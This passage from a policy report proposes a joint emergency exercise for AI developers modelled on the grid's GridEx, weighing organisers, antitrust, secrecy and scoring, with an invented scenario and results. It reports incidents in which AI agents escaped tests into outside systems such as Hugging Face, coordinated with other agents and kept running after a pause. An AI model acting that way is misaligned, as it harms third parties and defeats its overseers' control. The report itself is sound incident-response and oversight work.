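The starting date is just as debatable. OpenAI could say it discovered the July incident on 20 July, when it found the link to Hugging Face. A strict regulator might choose 27 June, when staff first traced suspicious activity to the test. An exercise could give a developer's engineers and lawyers the same incomplete evidence and ask them to decide, hour by hour, whether the clock has started. If the engineers decide on the first day that it has, and the lawyers don't agree until the fourth, the company would have missed New York's deadline by the engineers' count.

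SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. But it doesn't require them to test their response plans, whereas CIP-008 requires utilities to test theirs at least every 15 months.

These laws also do little to get a warning to the victim. In the Medicare case, a developer could have met all three deadlines by reporting to authorities in California, New York and the EU while nobody at Services Australia knew that an agent had been inside its portal.

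## Which body could run such an exercise for AI developers

The new reporting laws do not require AI developers to rehearse an emergency together, so an organiser would have to give them some other reason to come. The E-ISAC has found such reasons for utilities since 2011, and its record suggests that an organiser needs five things:

- A way to bring companies in, by authority or by offering something they want. The E-ISAC offers free materials, credit for required tests and other companies to practise with. In 2023, this attracted all 17 Reliability Coordinators but no company that dealt only in gas.
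- Steady funding. NERC's money comes from electricity bills, so no single utility can threaten to withhold it.
- Separation from enforcement. The E-ISAC's code keeps possible violations away from NERC's auditors, but the trustees who set that policy also oversee the auditors and could change it.
- Protection for what companies reveal. The code doesn't bind the other players, and Congress keeps renewing the 2015 information-sharing law for short periods.
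- Access to officials who can act. Senior officials attend the executive tabletop, though many have left office by the next one.

GridEx has therefore run for fifteen years with questions of participation, separation and protection only partly settled, and an AI exercise could probably start the same way. But the E-ISAC has rarely had to worry about funding or getting officials to attend, and a body without the money or the officials would find the work much harder.

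### The candidates compared

The table applies these conditions to the bodies that could plausibly organise an exercise for AI developers. The ratings are judgements, and new legislation could change several of them.

| Candidate | Bringing developers in | Steady funding | Separation from enforcement | Protection for information | Access to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-ISAC, for comparison | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
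| Frontier Model Forum | Partly; most large US developers belong | Partly; members pay | Yes; it enforces nothing | Partly; members have an agreement | Weak |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Partly; developers cooperate voluntarily | Partly; depends on Congress | Yes, for now | Partly | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Partly; developers cooperate voluntarily | Partly; depends on ministers | Yes, for now | Partly | Yes, in the UK |
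| Planned federal AI information centre | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Partly; the 2015 law covers only cyber threats | Yes |
| Private auditors | Weak; each serves its own clients | Yes; clients pay fees | No | Partly; depends on contracts | Weak |
| Standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Weak |
| Self-regulator under a government regulator | Yes, if membership is compulsory | Yes | Only with a rule like the E-ISAC's | Yes, if the law provides it | Yes |

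The Frontier Model Forum could start soonest. It already has staff, an information-sharing agreement and members who work together on technical problems. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum was taking comments in late 2026 on a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model past its safeguards. The Forum is not a regulator and can't punish a member that admits a mistake to its staff.

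The Forum's weakness is that it depends on the companies it would be testing. NERC can risk annoying one utility out of hundreds, but the Forum has only a handful of members, and a large one could threaten to leave over an embarrassing report. Elon Musk's xAI was the one major developer outside the Forum when Lawfare published an early proposal for an AI self-regulator in April 2026. The Forum would need to invite non-members as players and let someone else write the public report.

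Two government institutes, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, test developers' models by agreement. They know the technology, can handle classified information and can bring in other agencies. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

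Neither institute can fine a developer, so neither yet needs to keep exercises separate from enforcement. But several proposals would turn CAISI into a regulator or make it part of a new one, and a developer's lawyer might reasonably ask who will hold the company's exercise records in three years. CAISI is also subject to freedom-of-information requests. The law exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but it is less clear that this covers a record that nobody answered the emergency phone.

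The UK institute would be a useful partner because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and because an incident can easily start in one country and cause damage in another. It could not summon the FBI or the White House, so it makes more sense as a co-host than as the main organiser.

An AI information sharing centre would be closest in name to the E-ISAC. Under the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director were to set one up, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A private organisation that launched as AI-ISAC in October 2025 is separate from the government's planned centre.

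Even if the federal centre opens, it may not suit this purpose. It would spread warnings about AI threats to critical industries such as banking and power, so its most active members might be companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, published by the technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, argues for relying on existing centres.

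Private auditors would see more of a developer's internal workings than any other candidate. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private organisations certify developers, who would gain a defence in some lawsuits. Illinois' SB 315 also provides for outside auditors. The White House accord of September 2026 asks its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, to use an external auditor or evaluator. The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire auditors by the end of the year and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

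An auditor would be a poor choice to run a no-fault exercise, because its job is to report shortcomings to the board. Players who know this will choose safe answers. Each auditor would also know only its own clients, so it couldn't test whether one developer can warn another. Auditors would be much more useful afterwards, checking whether a developer had fixed the problems the exercise revealed.

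### Who has proposed a self-regulator

Most American proposals in 2026 took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, who must join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, much as FERC supervises NERC.

The most detailed plan is Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes an industry body. Thomas argues that such a body can write rules faster and with more expertise than a government agency, and can pay the roughly $1 million a year that a good AI engineer costs. Congress already relies on industry bodies for futures trading, grid reliability and horse racing. Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 computing operations. Independent governors would hold a majority on the board, and a charge on companies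 that supply computing power would fund the body.

Thomas borrows selectively from NERC. He thinks the industry has too much room to respond inadequately to FERC's orders, because FERC can't write a standard itself. The supervisor he proposes could impose its own rule, as the SEC can. He likes NERC's Reliability and Security Technical Committee, in which industry experts can raise new risks with the board. Each AI developer would appoint a safety officer to a similar committee.

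That committee would be well suited to host an exercise, because its members would already know each other and have authority inside their companies. But Thomas proposes no rule to stop the self-regulator's auditors from using what a safety officer admits during the exercise. He would separate enforcement staff from the engineers who design safety tests, but that wouldn't prevent this. An exercise inside his self-regulator would need something like the E-ISAC's code from the start.

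Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar standards body on 14 July 2026, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator reporting to the SEC. The plan's supporters hoped to replace the government's improvised interventions in particular releases with something more predictable, according to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*.

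The administration circulated a draft order, but it had stalled by August, according to a headline in The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then moved ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch a body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

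Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李's Chinese summary of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the body would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and accredit auditors. A joint exercise would fit well with the reporting rules, since it would show whether staff can follow them under pressure. But the founders did not expect to evaluate Meta's models in the first round. Meta has disclosed that its own agents entered outside systems, so an exercise without it would lack an obvious participant.

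In 2024, Christopher Covino proposed a body modelled on NERC in CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*. His argument was mainly political. He thought Republicans and the industry would block a conventional AI regulator in Congress, but noted that both had supported a non-government body to write cybersecurity standards for water companies. He suggested that AI developers might accept self-regulation as the lesser evil, and that the Frontier Model Forum could grow into the body that enforces it. He conceded that critics would worry about weak standards, so he wanted a technically competent agency to oversee the body and civil society to have a say. He also noted that the grid's system took decades to develop.

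A third model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams of experienced operators visit each plant, grade it and discuss the grades with the chief executives. It keeps the grades confidential, but executives see how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer takes the assessments into account. INPO has no government powers and relies on the companies' shared interest in preventing another serious accident, which could threaten the whole industry.

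INPO's method may suit an exercise better than FINRA's. A respected engineer from a rival company can spot an evasive answer that an outside facilitator would miss, and a chief executive may care more about a poor grade in front of her peers than about a small fine. But AI developers would have to admit a competitor's engineer, and few would do that without strict limits on what the engineer could see.

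Self-regulators also tend to change over time. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control over the brokers' self-regulators in 1975, after gaps in their performance became clear. A body that starts as a friendly forum for AI developers could likewise become an arm of the government within a few years. Legislators should therefore put any rule that walls off the exercise in the statute, because a board under pressure from its supervisor could easily remove an internal policy.

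### Why the model might transfer

AI developers have the kind of coordination problem that GridEx tests. In the 2026 incidents, the evidence, the authority to stop a model and the duty to respond belonged to different organisations, so no company could have practised the whole response alone.

GridEx's local scripts also suit companies that guard secrets, because a developer could use its own systems and staff without telling the organiser how its models work. Suppose that in the shared scenario an agent has stolen credentials from a software supplier. The planners at OpenAI and Anthropic would each choose which of their own company's internal tests the agent came from. The organiser would need to know only when each company warned the others and what the warning contained.

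The small number of developers makes their responses easier to compare. An organiser with six developers could put an observer in every control team and give each company several identical injects. It could then compare how long each company took to respond, which the E-ISAC can't do reliably.

Money should not be an obstacle either. Ten full-time staff at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, or about $1.7 million for each of the accord's six signatories, and an exercise team would need only a few people. It would be harder to stop a developer from withdrawing its share after a bad result. One way would be for the companies to commit the money for four years at a time.

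Finally, companies can hold a joint exercise without sharing a power grid. American banks and brokers compete much more directly than most utilities do, yet their trade association, SIFMA, has run a cyber exercise, Quantum Dawn, since 2011. A trade association without regulatory powers can therefore organise a recurring exercise among rivals. The comparison somewhat overstates how easily AI developers could do the same, because banks already have demanding regulators who ask about their emergency plans.

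### Competition and antitrust

The most common objection is that AI developers are rivals and utilities mostly are not. A utility loses nothing if its neighbour recovers quickly from an attack, and may avoid an outage itself as a result. An AI developer may gain customers while a competitor's model is switched off, so it has less reason to help and might be tempted to learn from the competitor's mistakes.

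Rivalry also creates a legal risk. American antitrust law can treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as a serious violation, even if their motives are good. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this could apply to agreements between developers to slow down while safety research catches up. On 18 September 2026, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact of this kind (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*).

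AI companies have asked for protection from antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a narrow antitrust waiver for safety work, but lawmakers and smaller companies suspect it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

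An exercise probably doesn't need the waiver. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats without much antitrust risk if they designed the arrangement properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for AI safety, but cautions that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Participants could safely warn each other that an agent has stolen a supplier's credentials, but discussing when each will release its next model would carry antitrust risk.

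The exercise would become awkward when several developers have to decide whether to pause a model, because notes from a joint discussion among their managers could look like a draft of a real agreement. The organiser could instead have each company decide alone and report its decision to a neutral control team. Players would use invented models and dates, and an antitrust lawyer would attend any joint session. These precautions would make the exercise slightly less realistic, but companies would face the same limits in a real emergency unless the government stepped in.

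The organiser could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The electricity industry received one in 2000, when the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it would not challenge a plan for power companies to exchange information on cybersecurity. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq, so this option seems to be available.

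Thomas suggests that if developers wanted firmer protection, the President could sponsor a voluntary agreement among them under the Defense Production Act. Such an agreement can shield participants from antitrust liability. The government used this power in 2020 to let competing companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An agreement of this kind would be excessive for one exercise but might make sense for a body that also set testing standards.

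### Secrets and investigations

Secrecy is a harder problem than antitrust law. Rivals can learn little of commercial value from a utility's contact list, but the way a developer monitors its agents may reveal how it trains them. Developers would also be easier to identify in a public report. If the E-ISAC writes that an unnamed utility took four hours to find a backup phone, it could be any of hundreds, but if an AI report says that an unnamed developer took four days to stop a training run, journalists would have only about six companies to consider.

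Including more organisations would make findings a little harder to trace. Testing companies, cloud providers and victims such as Hugging Face would all have roles in the exercise, and the report could describe failures between organisations without identifying which one caused them. Some findings will still be traceable, and the organiser should tell developers so before they join, because falsely promising anonymity would do more damage than warning them.

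Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before aviation regulators see the reports. The regulators have agreed not to use these reports for enforcement, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. A neutral body could likewise collect each developer's confidential account of an AI exercise, compare the accounts and pass on only the lessons.

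AI developers, though, don't have the clear promise that pilots have from their regulator. The FTC is investigating several AI developers and will probably demand documents and testimony, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A developer might fear that a frank after-action report would end up in that investigation. Lawyers could label some of the report as legal advice, but engineers would get little use from a report they couldn't circulate.

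The government has made this harder for other industries too. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security replaced the council through which it discussed security with critical industries. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter dropped the legal protection companies had relied on. An AI exercise would therefore need its own legal protection. At a minimum, the FTC and the states could promise not to use answers given in an exercise as evidence of a violation. They should still be free to act on real incidents, or a developer could avoid enforcement over an incident by mentioning it during the exercise.

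### Acting without a disaster

NERC gained legal force only after the 2003 blackout, and INPO exists because of Three Mile Island. This suggests that AI developers will not accept a strong organiser until something terrible happens. The July attack on Hugging Face led to much discussion, but the accord that followed has no penalties. In March 2026, the White House had already advised Congress not to regulate AI through a single rule-making body (Gold, 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*). Senators left for their pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

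Participation in GridEx has always been voluntary. Utilities cooperated voluntarily for nearly four decades before NERC's standards became mandatory in 2007. AI developers could likewise start with a voluntary exercise and strengthen it later.

But this reply is only half convincing. The first GridEx took place four years after those standards took effect, and NERC's legal status gives the E-ISAC secure funding and a membership that can't simply leave NERC. GridEx shows that an exercise can be voluntary when a compulsory system supports it. Quantum Dawn has similar support from financial regulators. A voluntary AI exercise would lack that support and might depend on the enthusiasm of a few chief executives.

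Governments could put some pressure on developers to take part without creating a regulator. California could amend SB 53 to make developers test their response plans every year and count a joint exercise as a test, much as CIP-008 does for utilities. A federal agency could ask a developer about exercises before buying its model. Neither measure would force a developer to join, but each would give its safety staff a good reason to ask for time to take part.

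### Developers outside the United States

An American organiser could not compel developers in China or France to take part, and US law would make it hard to share sensitive findings with the Chinese ones. These limits matter because Chinese developers are not far behind American ones. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and Eastland and Cook describe it as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Several Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and they could not switch off the downloaded copies if a model caused an incident.

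Thomas would make foreign companies follow his self-regulator's rules in the American market without giving them a vote. That might work for testing standards, but a joint exercise requires the foreign companies to take part. Canadian utilities join GridEx even though FERC has no power over them, because they share a grid with American utilities and the two governments trust each other. Among foreign AI developers, only the European ones have a comparable relationship with the US government.

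For a first exercise, it would be enough for American developers to practise finding an emergency contact at a Chinese company and sending it a warning that contains no secrets. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a secure channel between the American and Chinese governments for serious AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If such a channel existed, officials could test it on the day of the exercise.

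Other governments may also give developers a reason to take part. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would require developers of the most advanced models to notify it rapidly of incidents and would set up a regulator to enforce this. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't address limits on how the government could use those reports, though a review published the same day recommended exploring protections for companies that report. Developers that want to sell in Australia will then need a working contact there, and they could test that contact during an exercise run from Washington.

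### Whether an exercise would only reassure the public

Critics of self-regulation could accept all these replies and still object that developers would use an exercise for publicity. A chief executive could tell a Senate committee that her company had spent two days rehearsing a loss-of-control incident, and few senators would know whether the company had fixed anything. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a similar concern, that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern without solving the problem.

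GridEx's record partly supports the critics. The exercise has a good reputation, but there is little public evidence that organisations other than the E-ISAC have completed its main recommendations. Legislators are also still deciding how strictly to regulate AI developers, so developers have more to gain from a good impression than utilities do.

An exercise can do some good even if a company joins for the publicity. For example, an engineer who discovers that she can't stop a training run at night will probably ask for the authority to do so. But developers would need to offer better evidence than this, and three kinds would be fairly easy to collect.

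The simplest public measure is a count of corrective actions. Each developer would give its external auditor a private list of the problems it found, with deadlines, and a year later the auditor would publish how many the developer had fixed. A result such as "forty of fifty" would reveal no secrets. The auditor should also report how many serious problems remained, because a developer could fix forty easy problems, such as outdated phone numbers, and leave the ten hardest.

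Organisers could also test the same task repeatedly without warning. For example, they might call each developer's emergency number on four random nights a year and record how long it takes to reach a person who can stop a model. With six developers, that would be 24 calls a year, enough to notice if most go unanswered.

Real incidents would be the most persuasive test of whether the exercises work. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the Medicare incident to tell the Australian government. If developers that took part in exercises later warned victims within a day or two, the exercises might be part of the reason. New reporting laws would be a less likely explanation, because they mostly require reports to authorities, not victims. But public criticism of OpenAI might explain the change just as well, and there may be too few incidents to tell.

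It would count against the exercise if participants failed in the same way at the same difficulty two exercises in a row, or if a developer cited its participation as a reason not to pass a reporting law. Developers should agree on what to measure and publish before the first exercise, because a company that has just done badly will find reasons to keep the results private.

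## A GridEx-style exercise for AI developers, worked through step by step

This exercise is invented. Eight AI developers take part, with three cloud providers that rent them computing power and two companies that test their models. For two days, these companies and the government agencies they would call in an emergency respond to a simulated incident. On the third day, chief executives and senior officials hold a tabletop exercise. All this would take much more time than CISA's AI tabletop of June 2024, which lasted four hours, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*.

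In the scenario, one developer's agents turn up inside the systems of Ostrey, an invented payroll company. That developer is called Larkmoor during the exercise, whichever of the eight plays it. Two security managers on loan from a real company play Ostrey from their own office. They haven't seen the script, so they won't be expecting a call.

### Choosing the objective

GridEx has several broad objectives because it has to suit hundreds of organisations. NERC said that GridEx V achieved six of its seven objectives, including improving communication and gathering lessons, according to Industrial Cyber's *NERC recommends emergency response plan review after GridEx drills*. Gathering lessons is a hard objective to fail, since almost any exercise produces some. Eight rival companies would do better with a single objective that they could clearly fail. In this exercise, the objective is for Larkmoor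 to warn Ostrey, the other companies and the government in time for them to act.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes exercises on other AI incidents, such as the theft of a model or tampering with its training. These would make good scenarios for later years, but a developer could rehearse much of its response to a theft on its own, whereas it needs somebody to play the victim if it wants to practise warning one.

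Besides the new reporting laws, the EU's code of practice gives developers an official reason to prepare for this scenario. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies have to assess and reduce.

The organiser also has to decide how severe to make the incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. It argues that the first kind needs response plans, while the second calls for investment beforehand to prevent it. The two days of play should use the first kind, because there is little point in timing a response that can't succeed. On the third day, the executives can discuss an incident in which control can't be regained.

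### Deciding who sees the scenario

In this exercise, only a control team of five people sees the full script, and each company's planner sees just the parts that her own colleagues will play. The eight companies are rivals, and a planner who knew the whole script could have her best people on call at the right moment to make her company look better than the others. The E-ISAC can share the GridEx scenario with every planner because nobody ranks the utilities, so a leak does limited harm.

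The control team still needs believable scenarios. One source is STPA, a method engineers use to work out how a system's controls could fail, for example because the person who can stop a test hears about a problem too late. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that AI companies share the resulting scenarios with government bodies, which could use them in tabletop exercises. It also suggests extending the analysis to senior managers, regulators and computing providers, who would all take part in the response.

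Each developer could give the control team two or three such scenarios, and the team could write the script around problems that several developers share. But the team would then hold a guide to every developer's weaknesses. NERC avoids creating a guide like that for utilities by leaving local scripts with them. The developers should therefore describe who would have to act and leave out how the agents got in. The exercise doesn't need those details because it tests people's decisions.

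No developer will want to play Larkmoor. The control team assigns the part by lot on the first morning, so all eight developers have to prepare for it. Seven of them won't use some of that preparation during play, but they will at least have checked whom they would call.

### Limiting changes to the script

GridEx planners can rewrite almost any inject, because a rural cooperative and a large utility have little equipment in common. The eight AI developers are more alike. They all test agents and have staff on call, so the control team can give them identical injects at fixed times. Each company's planner fills in the name of the internal test, the people on duty and the tools they use. She can ask for a correction if a detail would be impossible there, but she can't remove an inject or make it easier.

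Developers can also run one part of the exercise more realistically than utilities can. Cedar Fork's operators only pretend to disconnect a district, because real people live there. A developer can start a harmless dummy program in several places on its own computers and tell its staff to shut down every copy. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is building tools to halt tests by type of task or agent. Shutting down the dummy program would show whether such tools work and whether staff know everywhere to look.

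Play continues overnight, unlike in GridEx VIII, which had a 17-hour gap between its two days. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents at Hugging Face went from a first foothold to control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A developer that learned of such an attack at 5 p.m. and waited until the next morning to respond would be too late.

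The ten injects below are all invented, as are most of their time limits.

| Time | Inject | Who receives it | Decision it forces | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 10:00 | Monitoring software warns that agents in a test may have reached outside systems | On-call staff at all eight developers | Pause the test, or record why it can continue | 30 minutes |
| Day 1, 10:45 | Ostrey announces that unidentified AI agents have attacked it | All developers | Who checks the company's records and answers Ostrey | 4 hours |
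| Day 1, 11:30 | Records show that Larkmoor's agents are inside Ostrey's systems | Larkmoor | Who calls Ostrey, and what to say before the facts are complete | 60 minutes |
| Day 1, 13:00 | A cloud provider finds that the agents also took over a customer's application | The cloud provider | Whether to warn the customer itself or give Larkmoor the name | 2 hours |
| Day 1, 14:30 | A testing company learns that Larkmoor's faulty test setup is also in use at other developers | The testing company | Whether to warn its other clients, and what it may tell them | 2 hours |
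| Day 1, 16:00 | Larkmoor's engineers and lawyers disagree about when it discovered the incident | Larkmoor | Which authorities to notify, and who settles the date | 4 hours |
| Day 2, 01:30 | A copy of the paused model is still running | Night staff at Larkmoor and a cloud provider | Whether they may stop it without waking an executive | 30 minutes |
| Day 2, 09:00 | A reporter points out that Ostrey's account contradicts Larkmoor's | Both press offices | Whether to correct the first statement, and who approves the new one | 90 minutes |
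| Day 2, 11:00 | The FBI asks Larkmoor to keep all its evidence, but Ostrey wants its stolen files deleted | Larkmoor's lawyers and security staff | Who answers both requests | 3 hours |
| Day 2, 14:00 | Larkmoor's researchers ask to restart the test | Larkmoor | Who may approve a restart, and on what evidence | 3 hours |

The first limit comes from OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. Even if everyone meets both targets, an hour could pass before the activity stops. OpenAI is therefore working on a way to end a test automatically if the people on call don't respond.

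The 10:00 alert is false for seven of the eight developers, and they can confirm this by checking their records. If every alert in the exercise were real, players would learn to pause without investigating. They might then ignore their monitoring software after it interrupted a few harmless tests.

The 13:00 inject resembles an incident in July. OpenAI reported that an agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and set up a base there for later attacks. In such a case, the AI developer may not know whose application it is. The cloud provider does, but it has to consider its customer's privacy, so it needs to take part in the exercise too.

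Larkmoor's call to Ostrey may be the hardest of these tasks. After OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the July attack, The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Larkmoor's lawyers may likewise worry that Ostrey wants the police to investigate Larkmoor. They will want to check every sentence first, while the security staff will want to call at once, and the 60-minute limit forces them to settle the disagreement.

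### Choosing what to score

GridEx has no scores, and some of NERC's published results measure satisfaction. After GridEx V, 96 percent of survey respondents said the exercise had met their expectations, Industrial Cyber reported. The share who said it had met them "very well" rose to 65 percent, from 42 percent after the previous exercise. Satisfied planners are more likely to return, but they can be very satisfied even if their company failed to reach anyone in time during the exercise.

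A small exercise can measure more because it can place observers in every company. Two observers at each of the 13 companies would make 26, whereas GridEx VIII would have needed more than 740. The observers should not work for rival developers. Each would record when events happened and who made the decisions, without copying technical details.

All the observers need to use the same clock. According to Willison, OpenAI first asked Hugging Face a question on 16 July, a day earlier than in the companies' written accounts. The difference may only be due to time zones, but it would ruin any measurement that has to be accurate to the minute.

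The organiser fixes four measures and their targets before play:

- **Minutes to warn the victim.** The clock starts when Larkmoor receives the evidence that names Ostrey. It stops when someone at Ostrey who can act on the warning confirms it. An unanswered email doesn't count.
- **Companies reached through a working contact.** Larkmoor has to warn the 12 other participating companies. Each counts only if somebody with the authority to act replies within an hour.
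- **Time to a decision about pausing.** This runs from the 10:00 alert to a recorded decision at each developer. A reasoned decision to continue also counts, or players could get a good time by pausing everything.
- **Recommendations closed within twelve months.** The period starts on the last day of the exercise. An outside auditor has to see evidence before counting a recommendation as closed.

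Suppose that the exercise produces these results, which are invented too:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to warn Ostrey | 60 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Companies reached | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 (75 percent) |
| Median time to a decision about pausing | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Recommendations closed | 20 of 24 (83 percent) | 15 of 24 (62.5 percent) |

Larkmoor gets the evidence at 11:30 and emails Ostrey's security address at 11:50. Nobody there reads the message, and Larkmoor reaches a security manager by phone at 14:00, so the result is 150 minutes. If sending the email had counted as contact, the result would have been 20 minutes, well within the target.

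Larkmoor reaches nine of the 12 other companies, or 75 percent: six of the seven developers, two of the three cloud providers and one of the two testing companies. The organiser should report the three groups separately, because the overall percentage treats all the contacts as equally important. If Larkmoor has missed the testing company that supplied the faulty setup, other developers may keep using that setup all afternoon.

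The eight developers take 20, 25, 35, 40, 50, 70, 120 and 240 minutes to decide about pausing. The two middle times are 40 and 50, so the median is 45 minutes. The average is 600 divided by 8, or 75 minutes, which is higher than the median because two developers are very slow. Only two of the eight meet the 30-minute limit. The organiser should publish that count as well as the median, which would still be 45 minutes if the slowest developer had taken a week.

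The auditor later finds that the companies have closed 15 of 24 recommendations. Suppose six of the 24 were serious, such as giving night staff the power to stop a model, and the companies closed only two of those. That would be a third of the serious recommendations, compared with 13 of the 18 easier ones, or 72 percent.

With so few companies, small changes in the results mean little. If Larkmoor reached ten companies the next year, the share would rise from 75 to 83 percent, perhaps only because one more person happened to be available. The warning to Ostrey is a single case, and a different developer will probably have to give the warning next time. A fall from 150 minutes to 60 would be encouraging, but it would take several exercises to show that developers had become faster.

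### The executive tabletop

On the third day, the 13 chief executives each bring one adviser, and 14 officials join them. Six hours of discussion would give each of the 40 participants nine minutes, compared with about a minute and a half at the GridEx VII tabletop. The group therefore doesn't need breakout sessions, so everyone hears what the others promise, and the antitrust lawyer in the room has only one conversation to follow.

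The control team starts with the decisions that took longest during play. If Larkmoor's night staff waited three hours for permission to stop the leftover copy, the facilitator asks its chief executive who should have given it. She should name the person and say whether they have that authority now.

The discussion then moves to a problem the players didn't face. The model that attacked Ostrey turns out to be one that Larkmoor sells and hospitals use. According to NDTV, proposals to require a kill switch for advanced AI have support from both American parties, but experts have questioned whether shutting down all AI systems would be practical. The facilitator can ask about shutting down just this model, including which of Larkmoor's customers would lose it first and who would tell them.

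In the last hour, the executives learn that someone is running a copy of the model on computers that no participant controls, so Larkmoor can't switch it off. The executives can only discuss what they would want in place before such an event, such as a way for cloud providers in different countries to warn each other.

### Deciding what to publish

NERC took more than three months to publish its general lessons from GridEx VIII. In this smaller exercise, the organiser has 60 days to publish the four measures, each recommendation and the name of the organisation that has to carry it out. Companies can correct factual errors in the draft, but they can't change a result or delay the report.

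The report lists the developers' times without their names, but this protects Larkmoor less than the others. The 12 other companies know that Larkmoor drew the part because it had to call them, so somebody will probably tell a journalist that Larkmoor took 150 minutes. If the developers won't accept that risk, the organiser could leave the time out of the first report and give it only to the participants. The public would then not see the most important result, but this may be acceptable if it gets eight rivals to try the exercise once.

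### How often to repeat it

The E-ISAC holds GridEx every two years and spends about a year preparing for each exercise. Attackers' methods change between exercises, but a transformer stays in use through many of them. AI developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace transformers.

OpenAI's account of the July attack shows how quickly the danger can change. On 12 May 2026, an agent left the first note asking other agents for a missing file. By 11 July, 60 days later, agents were breaking into Hugging Face. The gap between one GridEx and the next is about twelve times as long. OpenAI had begun training the model mainly responsible only that May or June, so planners who had settled their scenario a year before the attack would have been preparing for older models.

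The example comes from one company and one unusual series of events, so it isn't enough to justify a schedule for the whole industry. But in October 2026, NDTV reported, citing Axios, that several people in the industry believed a major incident could occur within six to twelve months. If one does occur in that time, developers on a two-year cycle might have held only one exercise beforehand, or none.

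Practising too often also takes staff away from their usual work. If each of the 13 companies assigned 25 people to the two days of play, the exercise would use 650 working days, many of them from the staff who watch for real incidents. Companies also need time to fix what went wrong, so an exercise every three months would mostly find the same problems again.

A full exercise once a year is a reasonable compromise. With only 13 planners to brief, the organiser could prepare it in under three months:

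- In January, the control team collects scenarios from the developers and fixes the measures and targets.
- In February, planners fill in the details for their companies and check their contact lists.
- In March, the companies hold the two days of play and the tabletop.
- In May, the organiser publishes its report.
- The following March, the auditor counts the closed recommendations, and the companies play again.

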